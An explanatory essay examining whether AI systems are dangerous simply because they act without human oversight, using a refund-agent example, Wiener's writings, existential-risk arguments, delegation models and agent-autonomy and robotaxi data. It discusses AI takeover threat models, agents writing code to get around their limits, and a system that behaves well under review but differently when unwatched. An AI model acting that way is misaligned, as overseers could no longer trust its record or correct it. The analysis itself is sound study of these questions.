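# Are AI systems dangerous because they act without a human in the loop?

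## The argument, the reply and the terms

Companies and governments increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry out decisions as well as recommend them. Many people worry that without a human in the loop, nobody will stop these systems when their choices diverge from human interests. A common reply is that people also act on their own, often against one another's interests, so acting alone can hardly be what makes AI dangerous. Anyone deciding whether to remove a person from a process needs to know how far each argument is right.

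An online shop might handle refund claims with an AI agent, a program that can act through other software as well as produce text. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether to pay. At first a clerk must approve each decision before it takes effect. Later the shop moves the clerk to other work, and the agent's decisions take effect immediately. Suppose the agent has turned down honest claims written in broken English all along. While the clerk is there, some of those customers get their money because the clerk notices the mistake. Afterwards, none of the customers it wrongly refuses get their money. Removing the clerk let the fault harm more customers, though it did not create the fault. If the clerk had been approving decisions without reading them, however, the change would have saved a salary and harmed no customer. And if the clerk had worse judgment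 than the agent, customers may even have gained.

### The terms

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. It comes in degrees, and engineers have drawn up scales for it. It is separate from how capable the system is. A simple thermostat can run a heating system for months with nobody present, while a chess program that only suggests moves has almost no autonomy, however well it plays.

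With a human in the loop, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, as the clerk did at first. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the clerk might watch outgoing payments on a screen and press a button to freeze them if needed. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches while the system acts, although somebody may look at the accounts afterwards.

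Divergence is the gap between what a system's choices aim at or bring about and what the people affected want. It includes mistakes, such as misreading a receipt, and wrong aims, such as keeping the refund total low when the shop wanted fair decisions. Reach is what the system can affect: its tools, its permissions, the money it controls and the number of decisions it makes. An agent that can pay out $50 at a time has less reach than one with access to the shop's bank account, even if nobody supervises either.

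### The two arguments

In steps, the argument from autonomy runs as follows.

1. AI systems make decisions that take effect without a person's approval.
2. Some of those decisions diverge from what the people affected want.
3. Where no person has to approve a decision, no person stops it when it diverges.
4. So AI systems that act alone will do some harm that a person could have prevented.
5. So AI systems are dangerous *simply because* they act without a human in the loop.

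Lines 1 to 4 are modest and probably true, at least if the person would have been paying attention. Line 5 adds the words "simply because", which the earlier lines don't support. The harm in line 4 requires a decision that diverges and a system with enough reach for the divergence to hurt somebody. Line 5 follows only if the absence of a person is enough by itself to make a system dangerous, whatever the system aims at and whatever it can affect. The thermostat is a counterexample. Line 3 is also weaker than it looks, since a payment cap or a customer's appeal can stop or undo a bad decision with no clerk in the loop.

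The reply from human autonomy has the same shape.

1. People also make decisions that take effect without anyone else's approval.
2. Some of those decisions diverge from what the other people affected want.
3. Often nobody stops them in time.
4. Yet hardly anyone thinks people dangerous simply because they act on their own.
5. So acting alone does not, by itself, make AI systems specially dangerous.

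The reply works against the claim that AI systems are dangerous simply because they act without a human in the loop, but it doesn't show that an AI system is as safe as the person it replaces. Line 4 may be true only because of other facts about people: a clerk handles a limited number of claims a day, can lose the job, and makes different mistakes from the clerk at the next desk. Employers also trust human autonomy less than the reply implies. Many shops would let a new clerk refund small sums alone but require a manager's signature for large ones. The main question is whether the things that make human autonomy tolerable also apply to AI systems, and the reply gives no reason to think so either way.

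### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an early version of the argument. In 1949 The New York Times asked him for an article on the coming machine age. The paper wanted a rewrite and then wanted to merge the two drafts, and Wiener, who was travelling in Mexico, gave up. A researcher found the essay in the university's archives in 2012. The newspaper then published extracts, which BeyondTHC reprints with this history.

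Wiener (1949), in *The Machine Age*, wrote of machines that learn from experience that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". The word "possible" matters because independence determines how far a machine can depart from what people want, but not whether it will. On whether it will, Wiener remarked only that people have no reason to expect such machines to be well disposed to them. In the same essay he described a nearly opposite danger, that the machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to have asked. Such a machine departs from what people want because it obeys a mistaken request.

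A year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) shifted the blame again, concluding that the danger to society comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined a machine that would govern a state. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The real danger, he thought, was that one group of people would use it to control the rest.

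In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) explained how a machine might escape correction without being very intelligent. It may work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands its method, and then human criticism comes too late to matter. To stop it in time, the operator needs a working switch and the information that it is time to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

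Speed matters in this way only if the machine is pursuing the wrong purpose, which Wiener thought could happen because people describe their purposes incompletely. If a machine learned strategy from war games, and the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted, it might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener argued that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really desire. This claim is narrower than the argument from autonomy, because the danger comes from combining a faulty purpose with the lack of any chance to intervene. An owner who could fix either one would be much safer.

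In the same paper, Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek slave who must often have controlled a less intelligent Roman master. If machines resemble that slave, making them more capable will in itself weaken human control, even if a human is still nominally in charge.

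Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He was an awkward opponent because Wiener drew much of his evidence from programs that learn to play checkers, and Samuel had written one, according to Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc*, a book with a preface from 1963. Wiener's 1960 paper claimed that such programs could outplay the person who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Samuel replied that a machine has no will and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. In his view, anyone who believed otherwise had to believe in magic or treat the human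 will as an illusion.

Even for systems that learn, Samuel's point about the will weakens the analogies to the slave and the genie. A slave had purposes before anyone enslaved him, whereas a machine starts with only those that its building and training produce. Wiener asserted that intelligence and subservience conflict, but he did not show that they do in such a machine. Samuel's objection does not affect the bottle factory example, because the factory could bankrupt its owner without having a will.

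Samuel's other claim, that nothing comes out which has not been put in, holds up less well today. In a checkers program of his time, the programmer chose the factors, such as mobility and the number of pieces, and the program worked out how much weight to give each. One could still call those weights subsidiary intentions. Developers of current AI systems do not write out the factors. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by Katja Grace and Nathan Young at AI Impacts in August 2024, describes developers as repeatedly modifying random systems towards desired behaviour, a process that leaves them unable to understand the resulting mechanisms. Everything the refund agent does may still trace back to its data, its training and its instructions. But the shop cannot use these to predict how the agent will handle a strange claim, which is what it needs to know when deciding whether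 to remove the clerk.

Wiener's 1950 book distinguishes a *constraint*, which is behaviour the design fixes unalterably, from a *preference*, which is behaviour the machine tends towards but could depart from. Wiener warned that without the rules of chess as constraints, a learning chess machine might turn without notice into a machine doing some quite different task. In the shop, a limit that the payment software enforces is a constraint on the agent. A trained habit of refusing doubtful claims is a preference, and further training or an unusual message may shift it. Samuel's confidence is reasonable where constraints control the behaviour, but most of what people want from a system that learns comes in the form of preferences.

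Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. Commenting on an older Wiener paper, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings", although he granted that computers had gone far beyond what Wiener had thought possible in handling information. He quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines come from human stupidities in material form, not from an independent will. The two men were closer on this point than their quarrel suggests. Samuel was right that the people who build and deploy a machine remain responsible for it, but that offers little protection if they learn of their mistake only after the machine has acted on it.

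### The modern statements

Grace and Young's list concerns existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or drastically limits human influence over the long-run future. The stakes are far higher than with refunds, but the list is useful because it breaks each argument into premises, with objections underneath, so readers can see where autonomy enters.

The first premise of the argument from competent non-aligned agents is that people will build AI systems that autonomously pursue goals. The argument needs two further premises, that people will not work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals. The conclusion that AI systems will control the future and direct it against human interests follows only if all three premises hold. A longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument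 for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, concedes that whether the argument succeeds is a quantitative matter, which depends on how many badly motivated systems there are, how far their goals differ from human ones, how much smarter they are than others, and how easily they can do damage.

Two other arguments in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* come closer to the claim that AI systems are dangerous simply because they act without a human in the loop. In the first, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people therefore hand most decisions over, and humanity loses control of the future. The list illustrates this with a child king who holds official power but cannot use it in his own interest because his advisers are so much more competent than he is. The case resembles that of the Greek slave, but it does not require a rebellious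 will. In the second argument, events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices, much as Wiener feared. Both end with the premise that a future without human control will probably be bad for humans. Grace and Young object that people do not generally lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will. That seems right as far as it goes. Losing control is bad for people's interests if whatever takes over steers away from what they want, so the premise about control depends on an unstated premise that this will happen.

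The list also contains an objection similar to the reply from human autonomy. AI Impacts writes that the argument about non-aligned agents appears to apply to human groups such as corporations as well, "so we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". Grace's longer essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, argues that corporations do things far beyond any individual, pursue goals that are clearly not those of humanity, and seek power, yet other organised groups have been able to handle the problems they cause. A commenter under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the forum LessWrong replied that some corporations could obviously pose such a risk if nobody kept them in check. Grace and the commenter may both be right. The example shows that power and divergent goals are not enough for catastrophe, but it is only partly reassuring because it depends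 on the restraints on corporations, and somebody would have to show that these, or others as good, hold for AI systems.

The fuller statement of the agents argument includes another form of the reply, which is that people already differ a good deal in what they want, and an AI system's goals might fall well within that range even if training is imperfect. Grace and Young also list an argument against this reply. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian may agree on policy today, but each might regard the world that either of the others would build with unlimited power as a catastrophe. If so, people tolerate one another's differences partly because nobody has very much power. An AI system whose goals fell within the human range could still be dangerous if it had far more power than any ordinary person.

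### Adding danger or multiplying it

Does autonomy add danger by itself, or does it only multiply danger that comes from elsewhere? A simple formula makes the difference clear. Let *N* be the number of decisions a system makes, *d* the share of them that diverge, *h* the average harm when a divergent decision takes effect, and *c* the share of divergent decisions that a human check stops. Then

harm = *N* × *d* × *h* × (1 − *c*).

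Suppose the refund agent decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, at an average cost of $50 per error. If the clerk catches 12 of the 20 errors, the daily harm is $400. Without the clerk it is $1,000. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any good decisions that the clerk wrongly reverses. If the agent made no errors, the harm would be zero with or without the clerk. If the clerk never read the claims, it would be $1,000 either way. Autonomy is a multiplier here because it removes whatever protection the check gave, and how much that matters depends on the other terms. For example, an error rate that nobody would mind in a clerk can be alarming in a system with great reach.

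If autonomy added danger by itself, some harm would remain even with *d* at zero. The loss of a human say might count as such a harm for people who think it bad in itself that no person decides whether they get a loan or go to prison, even if the decisions are good. This is a serious view about what people are owed, but it does not show that an AI system will do anything they would want to stop. Autonomy could also change how a system chooses, which seems closer to what Wiener had in mind when he wrote of defiance. The formula treats *d* as fixed, as though a system would choose the same way whether or not anyone was checking. If a system behaved well under review and differently without it, removing the person would raise the share of divergent decisions as well as let more of them through. Autonomy would then be worse than a simple multiplier, and a record of good decisions under the clerk's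 review would be poor evidence of what the agent will do alone.

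## Separating autonomy from goals, ability and reach

To tell what removing the clerk did, the shop first has to write down which decisions the refund agent makes alone. Engineers have had scales for this since the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of automation for underwater vehicles that a person operates from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer does the whole job. The boundary between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the person stops it in time. They offered the levels as a range of design options. For one-of-a-kind undersea tasks, they preferred to keep people in charge of planning because nobody then knew how to build a robot that could manage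 alone.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. It describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI), so that only the user's role changes. The same comparison can be applied to the refund agent, with the clerk as its user.

| Level | User's role | What the refund agent does | What the clerk does |
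|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up an order or drafts a reply when the clerk asks | Works through the claim and decides it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Handles some claims while the clerk handles others | Divides the work, edits drafts and can take over any claim |
| 3 | Consultant | Handles whole claims, but asks for advice on doubtful ones | Answers questions and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Decides claims, stopping only when it is stuck or when an action is on the shop's approval list | Approves or rejects those actions |
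| 5 | Observer | Decides and pays every claim | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The shop needs to know more than the agent's level. At level 4, the shop chooses which actions need approval. The clerk is in the loop for every payment if the shop's list includes them all, as at the start of the example, but if it includes only payments above $500, the agent decides nearly everything alone. A more useful record lists, for each kind of decision, who chooses the outcome, who must agree before it takes effect, how long anyone has to stop it and whether anyone can undo it afterwards. For refunds under $50, an entry might record that the agent chooses and pays, the clerk sees the payment on a screen, and the money leaves after an hour.

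The record should also show who draws up the options. The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide on paper, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even though the managers still sign off. If the refund agent only offers the clerk a choice between refusing a claim and paying half, the clerk has formal authority but will rarely make a full refund.

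Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds approvals, then advice and so on, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level. This seems to make the level depend on ability, which the scale was supposed to leave out. An agent that never asks for help and gets half its claims wrong would miss the target and receive a low level, although nobody is checking it.

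### Autonomy without reach, and reach without autonomy

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools and so is similar to reach. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator runs continuously in the background, processing large numbers of calculations unsupervised. It has high autonomy but can do very little. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

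The shop could let the agent issue $5 vouchers overnight without supervision, or give it access to the bank account and have the clerk approve every transfer. The voucher agent has more autonomy, but if the clerk carelessly approves one large transfer, the shop could lose more than it would from months of bad vouchers. Ability also varies separately from autonomy, as with the thermostat and the chess program.

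In practice, changing an agent's autonomy can also change its reach. A clerk who has to read each claim limits how many the agent can settle in a day. Without the clerk, the agent may settle far more, even with the same tools and permissions.

Much of the literature uses "autonomy" more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent, and treats autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside goal-directed behaviour, learning, interaction with an environment and coherence over time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also rates autonomy separately from capability and domain of use. It argues that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a misuse or malfunction, which agrees with the formula for harm. However, its top level of autonomy covers systems that can acquire resources, create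 further agents or modify their own deployment, and these are largely forms of reach.

Some definitions of autonomy also include goals. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a three-level scale from 1990. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks responsible human oversight. This definition is bound to make autonomy look dangerous, because a system that picks its own objectives may well pick ones that diverge from what people want. But they also write that level 2 autonomous weapons without responsible human oversight would be enough to pose an existential threat. Those weapons would still pursue objectives set by people, so most of the danger must come from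 what they can destroy.

When somebody finds that more autonomous systems are riskier, then, it is worth asking what else increased along with the autonomy.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim that AI systems are dangerous because they are autonomous. The paper, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, concludes that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent.

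Mitchell and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels by how far the AI model controls the flow of a program. In a *simple processor*, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. A *router* chooses between paths that people have written. At the *tool call* level, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs. A *multi-step agent* also decides whether to continue and what to do next. A *fully autonomous agent* can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints".

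To reach their conclusion, they reviewed research, industry surveys, case studies, product descriptions and news articles. They collected statements about what agents are and about their benefits and harms, grouped these under 14 values such as privacy and accuracy, and reasoned about how increasing autonomy would affect each one. They did not count accidents or losses at each level of autonomy, so their conclusion is a judgement that depends on the reasons they give for each value.

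The paper's reasons for thinking that risk rises with autonomy are fairly persuasive for some values. Errors can build up over many steps, for example, and an agent with access to both phone conversations and social media could publish intimate information. But for assistiveness, efficiency, relevance and sustainability, the paper found that risk may or may not increase with autonomy. An accurate agent saves people more time as it takes on more of the work, whereas an inaccurate one leaves them with more mistakes to trace. Equity and humanlikeness are also uncertain because the paper's discussion and summary table disagree. For equity, the discussion allows that risk could go either way, while the table shows it rising. For humanlikeness, the discussion has risk rising, while the table shows that it could go either way. So it is unclear whether risk rises with autonomy for at least four of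 the 14 values, and perhaps for six.

A more serious problem is that reach also increases along the scale. At each level the model influences more of the program, and at the top it can write functions that no developer provided. Several of the paper's reasons concern this growth in reach more than the absence of a person. On security, Mitchell and colleagues point out that at the first four levels developers control the code an agent can access and can block it from communicating with outsiders, but at the fifth the agent can create breaches they did not foresee. On flexibility, they warn that an agent connected to somebody's bank account could drain it. Feng and colleagues' exercise avoids this problem by holding the tools constant.

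The levels also don't measure whether a person is involved. A router that sends every insurance claim to either payment or refusal is only one level above the bottom, but it could ruin people with nobody watching. An agent at the top level might write code that an engineer reads before every run.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. The case is good evidence that a human check can be very valuable when a wrong decision could start a nuclear war, but weaker evidence that risk rises with autonomy in general. The same false signal would have been harmless in a system that could only turn on a lamp.

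Their argument is strongest for the top level. The shop can calculate the worst that its voucher agent could do in a night, because it set the limits. It cannot calculate this for an agent that can write code to get around those limits. In Wiener's terms, such a system has preferences but no constraints, and the people who deploy it no longer decide how much it can affect.

### When handing over a decision pays

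Economists have a standard way to work out whether to let an agent decide when its tools and permissions stay fixed. Let the right refund vary from claim to claim with standard deviation *s*, and suppose only the agent sees the right refund for each claim. Let *b* be the agent's bias, the amount it adds to or subtracts from every refund. The loss from a mistake is the square of the error, so a $20 error is four times as bad as a $10 error.

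If the shop keeps the decision, the best it can do without seeing the individual cases is to pay everyone the average. The error is then the distance between each right refund and the average, and its expected square is *s*². If the shop delegates, every refund is wrong by exactly *b*, at a cost of *b*². The shop should therefore delegate when

*b*² < *s*².

With *s* = 10 and *b* = 3, the loss per claim is 9 if the shop delegates and 100 if it keeps the decision. With *b* = 12, the loss from delegating rises to 144, so the shop should keep the decision. With *b* = 0, autonomy causes no loss. *Behavioural feasible set* attributes to the economist Dessein the result that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating. This example is the simplest version of that result. The more the agent knows that the person doesn't, the further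 apart their preferences can be. A clerk who reads the claims would miss less of the variation between them than an owner who pays everyone the average, so an agent would need a smaller bias to improve on the clerk than to improve on the owner.

The model assumes that the agent reads every claim correctly. If it also makes random errors with standard deviation *e*, the average loss from delegating is *b*² + *e*². For an agent with *b* = 3 and *e* = 11, that is 130 per claim, so the shop should not delegate to it even though its aims are almost right. The result also depends on squaring the errors. If the loss were simply the size of the error, and the right refunds followed a bell curve with *s* = 10, keeping the decision would give an average loss of about 8 per claim. An agent with a bias of 9 would then be worse than no agent, although with squared errors its loss is 81, compared with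 100 for keeping the decision.

A single number for bias can also hide errors that cancel out. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses squared losses to model people who may hand a choice to generative AI, and lets the bias differ between situations, so the relevant measure is the average of the squared bias. Suppose the refund agent underpays claims in broken English by $12 and overpays an equal number of other claims by $12. Its average bias is zero and the shop's total spending looks right, but the bias still adds 144 to the squared loss on each claim.

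The shop probably won't know the agent's bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal (the party handing over the decision) who knows only the largest bias the agent could have and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. The best policy is the one that would be best if the bias were certain to be that large. This rule is cautious, but the principal doesn't necessarily have to keep the decision, because it can restrict which actions the agent may choose.

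A cap on refunds shows how much a restriction can help. Suppose the right refunds are spread evenly between $0 and $35, which makes *s* about 10, and the agent adds $12 to each. The average squared error is about 102 if the shop keeps the decision and 144 if it delegates freely. If the payment software limits every refund to $23, claims worth less than $11 still get $12 too much, but all the others get $23, which is right on average for that group. The average squared error from delegating falls to about 78, so the shop should now delegate, even though the cap has changed only the agent's reach and not its goals or ability.

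Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) separate the same three factors in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, calling them value alignment, epistemic accuracy and reach. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain –5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two values the box doesn't contain before he decides. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him choose would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob values each outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, which lowers her average to about 1.92, so she loses slightly more from his different values than she gains from his better information.

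In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can reach only three boxes and Bob can reach two more, both of them good. The average payoff is about 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob. Herrmann and colleagues note that greater reach can just as easily make delegation worse if the extra options are bad.

They also prove that a person willing to delegate any possible decision needs an agent whose values are nearly identical to their own, because for some decisions even a small difference leads to the wrong choice. Considerable differences are tolerable when the person delegates only one kind of decision, provided the agent knows enough more than they do. The proof assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and update their beliefs perfectly, which neither people nor current AI systems do. Still, it suggests that a good record of handling refunds is weak support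 for letting the agent run the whole shop.

### An incomplete goal without correction

In the delegation model, the bias stays the same however long the agent works. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a case where the damage grows. A person cares about several attributes of the world, gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them, and leaves it to optimise. Because all the attributes compete for limited resources, past some point the robot can raise the attributes in its goal only by lowering the ones left out.

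Their example is a system that ranks online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But shifting more resources still increases revenue and quality, so the system continues. If no quantity can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start, though anyone who measured only revenue and quality would have seen steady progress.

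Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much worse than this. Under certain conditions, for any level of utility, optimising the incomplete goal eventually leaves the person below it. The main condition is that for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that states too far in any direction are either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with limited resources, can satisfy this condition. The result also requires that at least one neglected attribute can fall low enough, that the robot continues until it has gained all it can, and that nobody changes its goal.

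Relaxing these assumptions changes the outcome. If the robot can keep the neglected attributes exactly as they were, any progress on a suitably chosen goal benefits the person. But it is hard to make a robot preserve many attributes that nobody has specified.

Alternatively, the person can check the state of the world regularly and then change the goal or turn the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot may waste resources, because it could ruin a neglected attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. The safest choice would then be to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can keep improving the outcome by setting its goal to the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks, and only until those attributes no longer matter more than the rest.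 Combining regular correction with protection for the neglected attributes leads to the best possible state.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the argument from autonomy, since without correction a small omission leads to an unlimited loss. But the correction in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a periodic change of goal, not approval of individual decisions. An owner who reads the complaints every month and rewrites the refund agent's instructions could prevent the slide with no clerk in the loop. A clerk who approves each refund according to the same incomplete instructions would not prevent it, just as inspecting each bottle would not have saved Wiener's factory owner.

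The result also suggests that greater ability can make delegation less safe. In the delegation model, an agent that knows more is always better for a given bias, but here a more powerful optimiser passes the best point sooner and goes further beyond it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among proposals to limit a system's optimisation power. It is uncertain how closely real systems fit the assumptions. Some current models diverge from what their users want, but a refund agent that settles one claim after another may never pursue any single goal to its limit.

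### How much autonomy people give agents

The most detailed evidence on how people combine autonomy and risk comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) from the interface through which other businesses use Claude. Claude then rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk, meaning how much harm would follow if something went wrong, and separately for autonomy, meaning how independently of human instructions the agent seemed to be operating. The researchers grouped similar actions and averaged the scores.

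The two scores often differed. Automated checks on the health of a computer system averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy but 4.8 for risk. Few groups of actions scored high on both. Hiding code to steal access keys did, at 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though Anthropic believes that many actions of this sort were security tests.

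A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the tool calls. This is an upper bound, because when the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right that no human was involved but sometimes found human involvement where there was none. So at least about a quarter of the calls probably had no human involved that Claude could detect. People were involved in 67% of the calls for highly complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. Of all the calls, 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 in this sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

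Anthropic also looked at Claude Code, its programming agent, where it could follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action beforehand (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong (being "on the loop"). That seems plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks that need more intervention. New users also start with a default setting that requires approval, which exaggerates the change.

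Autonomy also grew without a matching jump in ability. The median turn (the agent's work from start to stop) lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases. If autonomy depended only on the models' ability, one would expect a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

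These findings depend on risk scores that Claude produced. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, and Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute measurements. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where people can test the results before they use them. The researchers analyzed each tool call in isolation, so they could miss a series of harmless steps that together cause harm, or a person who reviewed the work later. They often could not tell whether an action was real or simulated. The scores describe what could go wrong, but Anthropic did not record how often something did, so its data can't show whether agents cause more harm when nobody is involved.

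## Comparing the system with the person who would otherwise decide

Finding out whether AI agents do more harm when no human is involved requires counting the harm they do and comparing it with the harm people do in the same job. People who reply that humans are autonomous too tend to assume that the harm is about equal, while people who fear autonomy expect machines to do more. There are now enough figures to check this for driving, but almost none for killing in war, where the dispute is fiercest.

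### What makes a comparison fair

To compare an AI system fairly with a person, both need to do the same task in the same conditions. Suppose the shop gives the refund agent the simple claims and the clerk the awkward ones, and after a month the agent has got 1% wrong and the clerk 4%. The shop has learned very little about which is more accurate, because the clerk might have got 1% of the simple claims wrong too. The shop could fix this by assigning claims at random. Nobody assigns car journeys at random, so researchers compare self-driving cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same parts of the same cities.

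The comparison also has to count the same kinds of harm for the system and the person. Until 2025, US regulators made companies report almost any contact involving a driverless car, even a scrape to its underside as it turned into a parking lot. In 41% of the collisions that the robotaxi company Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Waymo cites a federal estimate that people don't report 32% of crashes with injuries to police, or well over half of those that only damage property.

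Even the choice between counting crashes and counting drivers in crashes can make a comparison misleading. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it will look twice as dangerous if it is compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

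The count should include every crash, whoever was at fault. A car that brakes for shadows might repeatedly cause other drivers to run into it without ever being legally at fault, and a company judging its own cars would have an interest in clearing them. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to an incident report described in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A fair count includes that death, and the count for human drivers should likewise include crashes in which someone else ran into them.

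A trial must also include enough cases for rare disasters to show up. If a clerk makes one ruinous payment in a million, a trial of 10,000 claims will almost certainly not include one. In the formula for harm, *h* is an average, so a single enormous loss can outweigh thousands of small ones.

### Waymo's own figures

Driverless cars come closest to meeting these conditions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles that its cars drove through January 2025 with no driver behind the wheel. The researchers took the crashes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and the mileage from Waymo. For the human crash rates, they divided police-reported crashes by state estimates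 of miles driven, using the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. They compared the rates of crashes in which any injury was reported, an airbag went off, or someone had a suspected serious injury or worse.

Waymo's rate was lower on all three, by more than chance would explain. Kusano and colleagues also sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also lower. No type showed a statistically significant increase, though the study could have missed a modest one among the rarer types.

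Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the estimate is 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo, or 95% fewer. The main types of injury crash compare as follows.

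| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
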